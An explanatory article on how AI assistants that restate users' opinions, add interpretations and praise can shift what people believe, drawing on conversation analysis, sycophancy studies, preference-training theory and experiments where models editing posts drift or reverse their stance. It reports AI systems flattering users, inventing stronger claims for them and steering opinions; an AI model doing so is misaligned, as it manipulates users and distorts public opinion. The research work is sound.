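# How AI assistants that restate users' answers and add interpretations can influence opinions

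## What an assistant does when it restates an answer

Conversational AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text how to reply to people in ordinary language. When a person gives an assistant their opinion, the assistant often begins its reply by restating it, and often adds something, such as a compliment or a reason the person never gave. People do this to each other too, and it is usually harmless. But assistants talk with a great many users, and if their additions regularly make opinions sound firmer than they were, or regularly favor one side, they could change what users think.

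It is hard to tell from existing research whether restating a user's answer influences their opinions. Conversation analysts, who study recordings of talk line by line, have long described how interviewers and therapists sum up other people's words. Other researchers have measured how far a chat with an AI system shifts political opinions. Few have tested the effect of restating by itself.

### One exchange, phrase by phrase

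In an invented example, an assistant asks a user whether cities should ban cars from their centres, and the user answers, "Maybe, but the buses here are slow." The assistant replies, "So you support a ban once transit improves, which is a thoughtful, fairness-minded view."

The summary sounds fair, but it keeps little of the answer beyond the topic and the connection between a car ban and public transport. The assistant has replaced "maybe" with "you support a ban". The user complained about the buses after a "but", as a reason to hesitate, and the assistant has turned the complaint into a condition, "once transit improves". This implies that the user will favour a ban as soon as the city meets the condition. That may be true, but the user may equally have other objections and have mentioned only the one that came to mind, or may have a strong view about a particular bus route and none about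 bans. The assistant has also changed "the buses here" to "transit", which makes a remark about one town's buses read like a position on transport policy.

English speakers mostly use "so" at the start of a summary to present it as what the other person meant, according to Deppermann (2011), in *The Study of Formulations as a Key to an Interactional Semantics*. Speakers can also mark an inference as their own, for instance with a first-person verb of thinking. If an assistant says "I wonder whether you'd support a ban if the buses were faster", it makes clear that the guess is the assistant's.

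The assistant then adds a compliment. "Thoughtful" is plain praise, but by adding "fairness-minded" the assistant also assigns the user a motive, presumably concern for people who depend on the bus. The user didn't mention fairness in the answer and might just want to get to work on time.

A *restatement* is the part of a reply that repeats or rephrases what the user has just said. In the example, it is "you support a ban once transit improves". *Added interpretation* is anything in a restatement that the user did not say, such as a motive, an implication, a category or a stronger claim. The firm "support", the condition and the concern for fairness are all added interpretation, even though the assistant put the last of these in a compliment. An *evaluation* is a judgement of the answer, such as "thoughtful", "correct" or "balanced". An assistant can restate an answer without evaluating it,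 and vice versa.

Studies differ in whether they count interpretation as part of restating. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) has a label for messages in which the assistant reflects and summarises the user, and the label excludes interpretations that add new content. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) groups restating and interpreting under "paraphrasing", which includes "It sounds like you did everything you could", and labels validation ("That makes sense") separately. A count using the first paper's labels would leave out most of the added interpretation that a count using the second's would include, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

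Real transcripts show the same mixture as the invented one. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a voice bot built on a 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to interview fifteen university students about AI. One student suggested that companies might use AI to generate data and to simulate a new job for trainees, who could then learn it "a little better". The bot called these great examples, repeated them, and added that AI "could definitely speed up learning processes and even improve accuracy". The student had mentioned neither speed nor accuracy. Zhang and colleagues distinguish affirming a person's contribution from endorsing a position the person has not yet settled on. Endorsing, they write, "supplies a stance rather than eliciting one". Their interviewer did both, often in the same reply.

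The bot presented that remark about speed as its own, but its next reply attributed a new claim to the student. Asked about downsides, the student had worried that work would become a matter of thinking up inputs for a machine, and that such changes might not benefit companies or the job market. The bot called this a shift to "prompt engineering" and continued, "And you're right, that could affect how many roles are needed". The student had not mentioned the number of jobs, so the bot was congratulating the student on a claim it had added itself. This is very similar to the car-ban reply. The excerpt cannot show how common this is, because the coding scheme had no category for it.

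### Gist and upshot

Conversation analysts call a turn a *formulation* when it summarises what another person said, giving the *gist*, or draws an implication from it, giving the *upshot*. Harold Garfinkel and Harvey Sacks introduced the word in 1970 for any remark in which speakers describe their own conversation. John Heritage and Rod Watson narrowed it to these two uses in *Formulations as Conversational Objects* (1979), and most later work follows them.

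Their best-known gist comes from a radio interview with a "Slimmer of the Year", which Kurhila and Radice (2023) discuss in detail in *Formulation*. The woman describes a protective shell, says she looked "a matronly fifty" at college, and recalls a weekend alone when she almost jumped in the river. The interviewer answers, "You really were prepared to commit suicide because you were a big fatty." The interviewer drops most of the story, picks out its darkest moment and makes explicit what the woman only alluded to. The woman agrees at once and carries on.

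The same 1979 paper includes an upshot that the interviewee corrected. The interviewee had said that "we" never hesitated to act where freedom was being abused, and the interviewer concluded that there might be "another occasion on which you will use the law against unions". The interviewee replied that it would not necessarily be used against unions, but against any body that abused its responsibilities.

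Later writers name the features of a formulation slightly differently. Kurhila and Radice list deletion, selection and transformation, while Hak and de Boer (1996), in *Formulations in first encounters*, list preservation, deletion and transformation. The lists differ only in wording, since what a speaker selects is what is preserved. Deppermann says more explicitly that a formulation preserves some of the earlier meaning, deletes some, and adds new aspects. On that description, even a careful summary adds some interpretation. Summaries differ in how much they add and whether the other person would recognise it.

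The car-ban reply sounds like a gist but is an upshot. A gist would be something like "You're not sure, and the slow buses put you off." Hak and de Boer note that an upshot presupposes a gist that the speaker has not stated. Here the unstated gist is the weak point, because the rest of the reply depends on how the assistant interpreted "maybe", and the user never sees that interpretation.

People can also restate an answer almost unchanged. *Reformulating and Mirroring in Psychotherapy* (2020) compares formulations with *mirroring*, in which a therapist repeats a key word or phrase of the patient's, such as "pity", and waits. The therapist still chooses which words to repeat, but mirroring adds no new vocabulary and invites the patient to go on, whereas a formulation tends to close the topic. The study's 200 excerpts from treatments for depression contained 147 formulations and 45 mirrorings.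 Even the psychodynamic therapists, whose manual advises restraint in interpreting, reworded what their patients said nearly twice as often as they repeated it. When one patient described how her mother dealt with spiders, the therapist offered "tough lady". After a moment the patient softened the description, saying her mother was a bit of a tough one.

### Why people restate at all

The most obvious reason to restate someone's answer is to check that you understood it. *Reformulating and Mirroring in Psychotherapy* lists this as one purpose, along with summarising, narrowing the focus, and exploring a story in more detail. Some AI systems restate answers for the same reason. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants wrote down their opinion on an issue, and an AI model summarised it above the question "Does this capture your view well enough?"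 Anyone who answered no could rewrite the summary.

Restating an answer also shows attention. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, students who praised the bot's listening pointed to its paraphrases, while others found its stock phrases ("wow, that's interesting") hollow. In the medical interviews Hak and de Boer discuss, physicians rarely sum up what a patient has told them before moving to the next question. By the standards of ordinary conversation, this can come across as a lack of interest in reaching a shared understanding.

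People also restate what others say for their own purposes. A radio host condenses a rambling call to give the audience something to react to. A negotiator describes the other side's offer in terms that suit his own side, and teachers restate pupils' answers to move a lesson along. Such slanted versions are more common in institutional settings than among friends, who usually have little to gain from them. Deppermann observes that formulations look like innocent checks of understanding but let the speaker steer the conversation without stating a goal.

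### A summary can clarify and still steer

Researchers have studied restatement most closely in psychotherapy, usually by looking at summaries that interpret what the client said. For example, a client says he wants more freedom, to go sailing and walking and to meet people, and his therapist replies that he is saying he wants to fill his days with things he loves once his life is sorted out. In *Diagnostic formulations in psychotherapy*, Antaki, Barnes and Leudar (2005) instead searched about eighteen hours of sessions for summaries meant to get the facts straight before any interpreting starts.

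Antaki and colleagues found many restatements, and even the plain ones steered the conversation. One client reports that he has fewer visions at his parents' house, where there are more people to talk to and more to do. The therapist concludes that the visions come mostly when he is alone with nothing to do. This is logically nearly the same as what the client said, and it gives the therapist the circumstances of the symptom, which is the purpose of history-taking. But it also shifts attention from the company that helps him to his time alone, which the therapy will focus on. The client waits 1.2 seconds before he says yes, and Antaki and colleagues suggest that he may be accepting with some reluctance.

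Another client says he does not know why his hallucinations happen. Earlier he had described the day of one of them: he argued with his father, felt some stress, went to his room to play on the PlayStation, then had a blinding headache and the vision. The therapist asks, "Are you saying you think it was the argument with yer Dad," and he says he would think so, yes. He now has a causal explanation that he did not have a minute before. In a third session, a woman gives a confusing account of her tablets, which a nurse has told her are a slight stimulant and her doctor has told her are not. The therapist needs a list of problems, so she records this as "no bedtime routine" and "sleep" and leaves out the conflicting advice.

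Antaki and colleagues conclude that offering people a paraphrase of their own words "masks the non-neutrality of the therapist's description". They also found that gists and upshots served much the same purpose, so you can tell little from the type of formulation about how far it steers the client. This does not make the therapists dishonest, since the summaries served the treatment they had to deliver. The study followed the talk but did not question the clients afterwards, so it does not show that anyone's beliefs changed. It is an analogy for AI assistants, and it applies mainly to how restatements are worded.

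### From a restatement to a changed opinion

A restatement can change what someone thinks only if the assistant adds something (*addition*), the user doesn't reject it (*acceptance*), and the user's own view changes (*change*). In the car ban example, the assistant adds "support". The user either objects ("I said maybe") or moves on. When a neighbour asks about the ban a week later, the user either gives the old answer or finds that they now support it, provided the buses improve.

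The process can stop at any of these points. Suppose an assistant restates a hundred users' answers and adds something to forty of them. If thirty of those forty users let the addition stand, and five of the thirty end up with a different opinion, then restating has changed the opinions of five users in a hundred. These numbers are made up, but they show why a high rate at one step is not enough to tell how many opinions change overall. The example also leaves out any effect on users who reject a restatement, who may end the conversation more sceptical of the ban than before.

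Addition is the easiest step to study, because researchers can compare the restatement with the original answer. Acceptance is harder to judge, because people strongly prefer confirming a summary to rejecting it, so a "yes" may mean very little. Hak and de Boer describe a woman who says she can't say no to people. Her counsellor tells her that she is "subassertive", she answers "Yes", and the label is treated as a fact for the rest of the interview. Hak and de Boer read her answer as a failure to object, which is weaker than agreement.

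Objections can also be partial. In one of the sessions that Antaki and colleagues studied, the therapist suggests that a client ended up on the ward because he hit the person who had him in court. He replies that that was a different guy, which corrects a detail but doesn't tell her whether he was there under a legal order, as she wanted to know. A person typing to an assistant doesn't have to respond to the restatement at all. None of the students in the study by Zhang and colleagues described the bot's endorsements as disruptive, and only one made a similar comment, saying that it had "spun its own, I guess, bias".

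### How researchers measure attitude change

Researchers cannot tell from a transcript whether a person's view has changed, so they ask participants to rate their agreement before and after the conversation, usually on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree).

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this type, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated one political issue on three such items and explained the rating in a text box. Most then talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the same items again. The effect is the chatbot group's average final rating minus the control group's, in percentage points, adjusted for each person's initial rating.

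The study needs a control group because ratings can change for many reasons besides the chatbot. If two groups start at an average of 50 on the car ban, and the group with the chatbot finishes at 58 while the group without it finishes at 52, the chatbot's effect is six points. Ratings would have risen by the other two points anyway, perhaps because answering a question makes people think about it. The six-point effect is an average, not the percentage of people who changed their minds. Everyone may have moved slightly, or a few people may have moved a lot.

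Some researchers report changes in standard deviations instead. A standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread around their average, and dividing by it makes results from different scales comparable. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) subtracts each person's rating before the conversation from their rating after it, then divides by the standard deviation of the earlier ratings. A six-point rise is 0.2 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 30 points, and 0.4 if it is 15. The same change therefore looks larger on an issue where people's initial ratings were similar.

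The control group in that study talked to the AI about neutral subjects such as recycling or artificial sweeteners, which accounts for any effect of simply chatting with a machine. This does not isolate the effect of restatement, because the persuasive conversations differ from the neutral ones in nearly every way. A clean test would give both groups the same conversation and vary only whether the assistant adds to what the user said.

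The choice of measure can also hide the effect. *Challenging Partisan Expectations* is about polarisation, so its formula for persuasion tracks distance from the midpoint of 50 and counts movement toward the opposite end of the scale as moderation. Someone who goes from 45 to 60 scores a positive 15, despite crossing from mild opposition to mild support. The formula as stated gives no direction for someone who starts at exactly 50, roughly "maybe" on the scale. The questionnaire also lists the AI's summary of the participant's opinion before the first rating. If participants saw them in that order, the "before" score already included any influence of the summary, and a before-and-after comparison would miss it.

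## How often assistants restate and praise, and what in their training encourages it

AI models almost always restate what people tell them when asked for emotional support. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, researchers gave six models Reddit posts about trouble with partners, families, work or mental health, and marked which of ten tactics each reply used, including paraphrasing, validation, advice and questions. Depending on the model, 95% to 100% of replies contained a paraphrase and 89% to 96% contained validation.

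The models seldom asked questions. In the first of the paper's two studies, questions appeared in 10.9% of replies from Meta's Llama 3.1, 5.9% from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and 0.9% from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. A question such as "Have I got that right?" would give the person a chance to correct the paraphrase.

Almost every reply restated something, but the study does not show how many added something, because its "paraphrasing" label includes interpretation.

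The replies also use the tactics in much the same order. Most open by paraphrasing and validating, sometimes after an "I'm so sorry", and may repeat both several times. They then give advice or information, with more paraphrases to connect it to the person's situation and some reassurance in between. To find this template, the researchers turned each reply into a string of letters, such as P for a paraphrase and V for validation, and searched for patterns that fitted many replies. They write the opening as [PV]+, which means any unbroken run of Ps and Vs, such as PV or VPVP.

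The full template fitted 83% to 90% of the models' replies in the first study and 60% to 83% in the second, which tested newer models on posts that had not been used to find the pattern. Human writers' replies were more varied, and the template fitted 40% of them in the first study and 6% in the second.

Replying to someone who flew into rages over a video game, GPT-4 Turbo first restated the problem as "intense rage and frustration". The reply continues, "It's understandable to feel passionate about something you enjoy". The researchers tag "It's understandable to" as validation and the rest of the clause as a paraphrase. This paraphrase replaces "rage" with "passionate", which is easier to approve of, although the reply later describes the person's reactions as concerning.

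These rates probably overstate how often assistants restate what users say in general. The researchers told the models to act as peer supporters and write an empathic response. Each model wrote only one message, so it had little reason to ask a question. The human writers in the first study had psychology degrees or similar training and were writing as if to a close friend. They paraphrased in 91% of their replies, so paraphrasing may be what anyone does when asked to be empathic. Someone who asks an assistant about a car ban has not asked for empathy, so the reply may be less empathic.

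### Chat logs from users who came to harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines real but unusual conversations. Its 391,562 messages come from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Many had come to believe that the chatbot was conscious or that they had made a great scientific discovery. The researchers used a Gemini model to label the messages. Averaged across the 19 users, 36.3% of the chatbot's messages summarised what the user had said, 37.5% ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas, and 65% offered praise or encouragement.

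The researchers noticed that chatbots often rephrased what the user had said, extrapolated from it, and then told the user that the idea was unique and had grand implications. One user recalled discussing whether an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient. The chatbot suggested exploring this further, calling it "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". In the car-ban example, this would be like telling the user that a complaint about slow buses could transform urban planning. The paper gives no count of how often all three behaviors occurred together.

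The individual percentages are also uncertain. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with only three of the model's nine "summary" labels and four of its thirteen "grand significance" labels, though they thought the model was possibly right in one of the disputed cases. If those small samples were typical, the true rate for summaries would be about 12%, not 36%. The summary label also excludes restatements that add content, which are the ones most likely to change an opinion. The paper also gives two overall figures for sycophancy, meaning agreement, praise or validation beyond what the facts support: more than 80% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 70% in another.

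The sample limits the findings further. Participants volunteered, many through a support group, because they felt harmed, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. When the researchers could identify the model, it was OpenAI's GPT-4o 81% of the time. The study had no comparison group of unharmed users, so it is unclear whether those users' chatbots summarised and praised any less.

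### Everyday conversations

The best figures on sycophancy in ordinary use come from Anthropic, the developer of the assistant Claude. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a random sample of one million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, counting each user once, people asked for personal guidance, such as whether to take a job. An automatic classifier assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

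Some of this sycophancy involved interpretation. Claude sometimes agreed that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. But the classifier did not compare Claude's summaries with what users had written. If Claude restated a user's "maybe" as "you support a ban" without flattering the user, the classifier could label the conversation free of sycophancy.

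Anthropic's 9% and the 70% or 80% in the chat logs are hardly comparable. Anthropic counted conversations with excessive agreement or praise, while the chat-log study counted individual messages and included plain summaries and encouragement. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which tests for social sycophancy, or protecting a user's self-image too much, has a similar problem. The test's validation score counts any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even at the start of a correct and independent reply, as *FIGS* (2026) points out, so a high score may reflect politeness.

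Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, sent 14 models 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement and counted how often each model agreed when it should have objected or added a qualification. The rate ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models, so a single figure for AI assistants as a group would mean little. Placing a short profile of the user before the message, as an assistant's memory feature might, raised the rate by seven percentage points on average. The rate was also higher for users who seemed closed to disagreement (34.2%) than for those who seemed open to it (14.0%). Users who answer "maybe" might therefore get less undue agreement than users with firm views, but the test does not cover whether assistants make tentative views firmer.

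Test results may not match what people see in the app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that the same models show different levels of social sycophancy in chat interfaces than through an API, the channel other software uses to reach them.

None of these studies measures how often current assistants restate or add to people's opinions in ordinary conversation. The earlier calculation assumed that an assistant added something to forty answers in a hundred, and there is still no measured figure to use instead.

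### How preference training can spread a habit

Developers usually train an assistant in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example replies to users' requests. Preference training comes next, often through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People pick the better reply from each pair, and the developer uses their choices to train a *reward model*, a separate model that scores replies. The developer then adjusts the assistant to write replies that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

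Suppose a rater sees two replies to the user who said "Maybe, but the buses here are slow". Both give the same facts about car bans, but one opens with "That's a thoughtful point". If raters pick the reply with the compliment a little more often, the reward model learns to score compliments higher, and the assistant learns to give them, even if nobody decided that it should flatter people.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens. A standard reward model uses the difference between two replies' scores to predict how likely raters are to prefer one to the other. If raters choose the more complimentary of two replies 60% of the time, the odds in its favour are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and its score is higher by the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. Ideal training then multiplies the probability of each possible reply by e^(βr), where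 r is the reply's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores, and rescales the results to add up to one.

In this example, training multiplies the odds of a compliment by 1.5 to the power β. If half the assistant's replies contained a compliment before training, 60% do afterward when β is 1, and 88% do when β is 5, so a mild preference among raters can lead to compliments in the large majority of replies. If only 1% of replies contained a compliment before training, a β of 5 raises this to just 7%. These numbers are invented, and the results hold only if replies with and without compliments otherwise score the same.

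Training can make compliments more common even if raters aren't looking for them. Shapira and colleagues show that a feature becomes more common when it is associated with high reward, whatever the reason. For example, if careful replies tend to begin by restating the question, and raters like careful replies, training can make restating more common even if no rater cares about it. More exactly, the feature spreads if the average of e^(βr) is higher among replies that have it than among those that don't, where r is a reply's reward score and β is how strongly training favors high scores. When β is small, this amounts to comparing average scores, but when β is large, a few replies with very high scores can decide the outcome.

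Shapira and colleagues mainly study agreement with false beliefs, but this part of their theory applies to any feature of a reply. In their experiments, reward models often gave higher scores to agreement, and the size and direction of the difference in scores predicted which way the assistant's behaviour would change.

### What raters prefer

Raters seem to like validation. *ELEPHANT* examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three collections of human preferences. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, which suggests that raters were rewarding warmth more than agreement.

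Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar but modest preference in three other datasets. They scored how far each reply favoured the user's position, then compared preferred replies with rejected ones. In a dataset where crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply, the preferred one was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. Excluding ties, crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable reply 59% of the time, close to the 60% in the invented example above. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to capture a range of values.

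Much of this agreement was warranted because the user was right. The datasets differed more when the user was wrong. For mistaken claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. What an assistant learns from human preferences therefore depends partly on which people the developer asks and how it asks them.

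There is much less evidence that raters like restatement itself. In the study of support-seeking posts, people who did not know who wrote each reply rated the models' replies between 4.14 and 4.20 out of 5 for empathy, and the human replies 3.71. But the human writers paraphrased nearly as often as the models, so paraphrasing alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Training may instead encourage restatement because it makes replies longer and can make them sound more assertive. For example, "you support a ban" sounds more assertive than "you're not sure". *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained to mimic human judgements favour longer replies, and that people judge assertive replies to be more factual than they are. Both explanations are plausible, but neither finding comes from a test of restatement.

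*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people clearly preferred an AI that validated them unconditionally, and warned that this preference could give developers an incentive to build sycophantic systems.

### Example replies and automated graders

Preference training may get too much of the blame for social sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small models whose developers had released a version after each stage of training. The table shows the models' social sycophancy scores on the *ELEPHANT* test.

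| Model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Almost all the increase came before preference training, when the models were learning to imitate example replies. Across this test and two others, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory, which predicts an increase only when the reward favours sycophancy.

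Part of the large jump in the table may come from a change in format, because Yang and colleagues had to prompt the pre-trained models differently and scored only their coherent answers. Raters' tastes could also have influenced the models earlier than the table suggests. If the example replies came from older assistants that had already been through preference training, the new models would have copied habits that earlier raters had rewarded.

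Developers also use AI models in place of human raters, and the instructions for these automated graders can accidentally encourage agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading instructions for values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on instructions for twenty values, and separately on instructions for their opposites. Undue agreement averaged 39.9% with the first set and 36.9% with the second. For supportiveness, the difference was six percentage points. The researchers had chosen the twenty values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Values picked at random made the model more sycophantic in some cases and less in others.

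Automated grading can also discourage sycophancy. Anthropic built practice conversations based on the ways users push back on relationship advice. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. Anthropic then tested its new model, Opus 4.7, by having it continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. It was sycophantic on relationship guidance half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Much else had changed between the two models, so Anthropic does not claim to know how much of the improvement came from this training.

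## How meaning changes between an answer and its restatement

When an assistant rewords a person's opinion, it can change how certain the person sounds, how strongly they seem to feel, or what their reasons appear to be. Researchers have mostly measured these changes in two tasks, editing people's writing and summarising reviews. In both, a model rewords someone else's view, so the results suggest how faithfully assistants restate opinions in conversation.

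### Ways a rewording can alter a view

The smallest change is to drop a hedge, a word such as "probably" or "might" that shows how sure someone is. The assistant in the car-ban exchange did this when it turned "maybe" into "you support a ban".

A rewording can also keep a person's position but change how strongly they hold it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked language models to improve Twitter posts. One person told Hillary Clinton to stop emailing them, and added a hashtag saying they were still voting for her. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B turned this continued support into eagerness, writing "Can't wait to vote for you".

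Sometimes the model adds a reason that the writer did not give. Another post said that liberals did not like Donald Trump's rise in the polls. A model from the French company Mistral wrote that Trump remained strong "because Americans keep choosing him to lead". An added reason matters even if the person's position stays the same. Suppose a user supports a car ban because of traffic jams, and the assistant says it is because of air pollution. Electric cars would then seem to address the user's concern, although they also cause traffic jams.

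A value-laden synonym refers to the same thing but changes how approving the description is. In one post, the writer asked whether the country was "so desperate" that it would consider "a 60+ woman" for president. Qwen3 32B reworded this as a question about whether people were ready "to embrace the power of experience". Both versions refer to Clinton's age, but the second turns an attack into an endorsement by presenting her age as a strength.

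The model may also put the person in a new category. In a post tagged #feminist, someone remarked sarcastically that wanting a better world apparently made them ugly. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B described the writer as "a vocal advocate for equality". An assistant could similarly call the user who complained about slow buses a public transport advocate, a label that suggests many opinions they never mentioned.

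Models can get the tone wrong too. One writer described summer ice cracking as "SO ALARMING" and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Mistral's model treated the sarcasm as real alarm and replaced the hashtag with #ClimateAction.

### Measuring stance drift

To measure such changes, a researcher can ask people to rate the original answer and the restatement on the same scale, without telling them which is which. *Stance drift* is the difference between the two ratings:

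d = s(r) − s(u)

Here s(u) is the rated stance of the user's text and s(r) is the rated stance of the restatement. The table shows invented ratings for five answers about a car ban, from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly in favour).

| User's answer | Assistant's restatement | s(u) | s(r) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Maybe, but the buses here are slow." | "You support a ban once transit improves." | 50 | 70 | +20 |
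| "Yes, ban them tomorrow." | "You're open to fewer cars." | 95 | 65 | −30 |
| "No, my mother can't walk far." | "You'd want a ban with exemptions." | 15 | 60 | +45 |
| "Probably, for the cleaner air." | "You see some benefits." | 70 | 50 | −20 |
| "Not keen, the shops might suffer." | "You oppose a ban that would kill local business." | 35 | 15 | −20 |

The mean of d, which measures directional bias, is −1, so on average this assistant favours neither side. But it has badly misrepresented all five people, and its restatement says that the person with the frail mother wants a ban, when their answer opposed one. The mean of |d|, which ignores the plus and minus signs and so measures total distortion, is 27.

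If the assistant had instead moved every answer up by 10 points, both means would be 10. Each person would have less reason to object, but every error would favour the ban, which is worse if the concern is public opinion as a whole.

People who rate the same sentence twice may give it 50 one day and 55 the next. Such errors mostly cancel out in the mean of d but add to the mean of |d|, so even a word-for-word repetition would appear to distort the answer a little. A study therefore needs a baseline, which it could get by having people rate the original answers twice. Stance drift also misses changes that don't affect the stance. It could be zero for a restatement that replaces traffic jams with air pollution as the reason for supporting a ban.

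### Models that edit posts

Tsirtsis and colleagues measured drift in nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. All but OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5.6 Luna have open weights. The 13 topics were abortion, atheism, climate change, cloning, the death penalty, feminism, gun control, marijuana legalisation, the minimum wage, nuclear energy, school uniforms, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The models improved existing tweets in one task and drafted posts from one-sentence arguments that people had published online in the other.

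The models had standing instructions to keep "the user's voice and meaning", but the requests varied. One was for a more engaging post, which invites some exaggeration, so the results may overstate how much a model would change the meaning in a plain restatement.

The researchers scored the texts with software that compares each one with posts and arguments that people had labelled as for or against. Scores run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the drift is the rewrite's score minus the original's. The score for the tweet about Clinton's emails, for instance, rose from 0.72 to 0.98. The score measures the software's confidence that a text is in favour, so a rewrite can score higher because it is clearer, even if the opinion is no stronger. But clearer writing should raise supporters' scores and lower opponents' scores, so it would not by itself produce an average shift toward one side.

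The models shifted posts toward one side. When Google's Gemma 3 12B improved tweets, the average drift was statistically significant on all six topics, and it was toward "in favour" on every topic except atheism. The other models mostly behaved similarly, with no clear shift in a few cases. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* that, overall, the models favoured gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and pushed against atheism and the death penalty.

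Those averages leave out rewrites that took the opposite side from the original, because a user would be unlikely to post them. Tsirtsis and colleagues counted these reversals separately. The table gives the share of rewrites that changed sides for two of the models. The gun control and death penalty rows come from the drafting task, and the other rows come from the task of improving tweets.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, for to against | Gemma 3 12B, against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna, for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against to for |
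|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.6 Luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma on most topics, but it still turned nearly one in five anti-feminist tweets into text the software classified as feminist. Across all nine models, that rate ranged from 17% to 61%. Some of these reversals must be scoring errors, since the software misclassifies about 18% of the human-written tweets on feminism. But random errors would go in both directions, and almost none of the feminist tweets became anti-feminist.

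The models' own opinions explain only part of this drift. When the researchers asked each model for a statement on each topic, the opinions it expressed were moderately correlated with its drift (r = 0.41). On atheism, the models wrote favourably when asked directly but tended to make other people's posts less favourable.

A preference for positive language may be another cause. Gemma moved tweets about Trump in Trump's favour and tweets about Clinton in Clinton's favour, which is hard to explain as a preference for one party. Many of the examples also become more cheerful. Some of the drift could come from the scoring if the software tends to rate cheerful posts as supportive. To check the scoring, the researchers told Gemma to hold conservative views, and its shift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as they made the instruction stronger. This suggests that the scores respond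 to real changes in stance, but it doesn't rule out some error from tone.

### From edited posts to public opinion

Tsirtsis and colleagues next simulated what might happen if many people let a model edit their posts. They adapted a standard mathematical model of how opinions spread, the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Each simulated person has a starting opinion and repeatedly updates it:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion seen in other people's posts

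The number λ, between 0 and 1, represents how stubborn people are. At 1, they would ignore everyone else, and at 0 they would adopt the average of what they read. The AI changes the opinions in the posts before other people see them.

A small change to each post can grow into a larger shift in opinion. Suppose the average opinion is 40 out of 100 and the AI moves every post a tenth of the way toward 70. The first edits add three points on average. Readers then shift a little toward the edited posts, and the AI edits what they write next. If everyone uses the AI, has a stubbornness of 0.3 and influences others as much as others influence them, the average settles at about 45.7. The total shift is 5.7 points, or 1.9 times the initial three. With a stubbornness of 0.1, the shift would be about 14 points.

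In general, this multiplier is (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)), where 1 − m is the fraction of the way the AI moves each post, here a tenth. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an invisible neighbour who influences everyone but whose own opinion never changes.

The simulation also used real networks from Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus. The Twitter network had about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower links. The simulation used the drift measured for Gemma as the effect of editing. When 60% of users let the AI edit their posts on abortion, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the initial effect, depending on how stubborn people were and how many started out in favour.

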